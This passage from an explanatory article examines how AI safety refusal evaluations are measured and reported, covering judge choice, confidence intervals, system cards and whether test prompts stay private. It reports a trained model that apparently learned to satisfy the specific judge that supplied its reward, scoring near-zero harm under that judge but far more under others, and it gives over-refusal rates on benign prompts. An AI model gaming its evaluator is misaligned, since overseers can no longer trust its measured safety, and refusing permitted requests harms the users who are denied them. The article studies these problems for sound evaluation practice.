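The standard deviation over seeds is below 1 point on both measures, but changing the judge moves the refusal rate by up to 9 points and the rate of harmful answers by 19. Qwen3Guard also supplied the reward during training, so the model may have learned to satisfy that judge in particular. Yu and colleagues report all this and accept that their near-zero rates of harmful answers do not hold up under independent judges, though their ranking of the training methods does.

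On 320 HarmBench prompts, Qwen3Guard labelled 25.0 per cent of the original model's answers harmful and GPT-4o labelled 25.6 per cent, so validating the judge on that model would not have revealed the problem. After training, the figures were 0.9 and 12.2 per cent. Two other training methods showed similar gaps. A tester therefore has to check the judge on answers from the model the claim is about.

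Ma and colleagues' error bars account for the choice of test conversations but not for the training seed or the judge. One of their trained Llama models answered safely in 58.5 per cent of the conversations in the MHJ set, with a margin of 4.2 points. The figures from five other judges, which they report separately, range from 69.3 to 77.8 per cent, all far outside that interval.

Their results also show why the unit of resampling matters. The 516 AdvBench conversations use five kinds of attack and appear to come from only about 104 requests. The interval for this set assumes that the conversations are independent, which gives the original Llama model a margin of 4.3 points. If all five attacks on a request always had the same outcome, the margin would be almost 10 points. For the average over all the test sets, Ma and colleagues resample each request together with all its conversations,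 which accounts for the dependence between them. Both kinds of interval appear in the same table, but their different assumptions are stated only in the explanation of the method.

One entry in the same table comes from 300 conversations instead of 537. Ma and colleagues report the lower count and a wider interval. To compare that entry with the others, a reader would also need to know why the other 237 conversations are missing and whether the 300 are a random selection.

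Neuwinger and colleagues turned 200 requests into 216,486 harmful and benign prompts in 60 languages. Reporting only "n = 216,486" would make their refusal rates look almost perfectly precise, but they calculate intervals by resampling the original requests with all their versions. These intervals don't account for doubtful labels on the benign prompts, which are a larger problem. Human raters agreed with 91 per cent of the "harmful" labels they checked but only 65 per cent of the "benign" ones. GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8 per cent of the benign prompts based on HarmBench, so in the extreme case, raters might not call any of the refused prompts benign. The researchers accept that their figures may overstate over-refusal.

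Developers publish results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. These cards also differ in format and often omit details that readers need. Even when a developer reports over-refusal separately, as Anthropic does for Opus 5, readers can compare its refusal rates with another company's only if both used the same prompts and judge and counted blocks by safety filters in the same way. NIST is working on a common format for public documents about AI and published a first draft in July, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). A useful template for refusal rates would include the coverage and a sentence on what the interval leaves out.

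### Published and private prompts

Publishing the prompts makes a result easier to check, but developers may then train later models on them. Some prompts, such as detailed requests about weapons or successful ways of getting past a model's refusals, could also help people do harm.

If the prompts are private, outsiders cannot rerun them, but they can still do the other two checks. They can recalculate the rate from a file of labels without reading any prompts, and they can write new prompts from the published specification. Checking the judge, however, requires reading the answers, which may reveal the prompts or contain harmful instructions.

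AAIMES Network proposes different levels of access. The public would get a description of the prompts and perhaps some artificial examples. Trusted bodies, such as government institutes, could receive more sensitive material, and the developer could receive detailed findings about its own model. But a developer that has seen the prompts its model failed on can train on them, so they are no longer a fair test of its next model.

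Another partial solution is to publish some of the prompts, as MLCommons does, and compare how often a later model refuses the published and the private ones. Suppose the tester publishes 100 of 400 prompts, chosen at random. At a refusal rate of about 80 per cent, the difference between the two refusal rates has a margin of error of 9 percentage points, so the comparison can detect only a large effect. If the tester instead published all of pool A and kept pools B to D private, a gap could arise because different people wrote the pools. The tester would need to compare that gap with the gap for a model that predates publication.

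This comparison also fails if a developer uses the published prompts to generate similar ones for training. The model may then refuse more of the private prompts too, so no gap appears. For this reason, AAIMES Network argues that testers need to withhold a large share of the prompts, though evaluators still disagree about how large. Testers can also put a distinctive piece of text, called a canary string, in the published files. Researchers can later check whether a model has learned the string, but they will miss copies of the prompts that circulate without it.

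Neuwinger and colleagues split their published collection into training and test parts and keep all versions of a request in the same part. A developer who trains only on the training part can therefore still use the test part. The split does not help if the developer unknowingly collects both parts from the web. Yu and colleagues withhold their attacking model, remove operational details from the attacks they publish and require users of the full collection to agree not to misuse it. These measures protect better against misuse than against accidental training on the collection.

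An independent organisation can also run the private prompts itself. NIST (2026) plans a programme, AITE, in which developers volunteer models for testing on hidden data in a closed environment. A similar service for refusal tests would let a second group rerun the prompts without publishing them, although everyone else would have to trust that group.

For a test that runs for years, the tester can publish each pool of prompts when a new one replaces it. Other researchers could then rerun the old prompts to check past results, while the current prompts stay private. A model may refuse the new prompts more or less often than the old ones, so the tester should run both pools on the same model before the switch. Otherwise, a change in the refusal rate could come from the new prompts instead of the next model.
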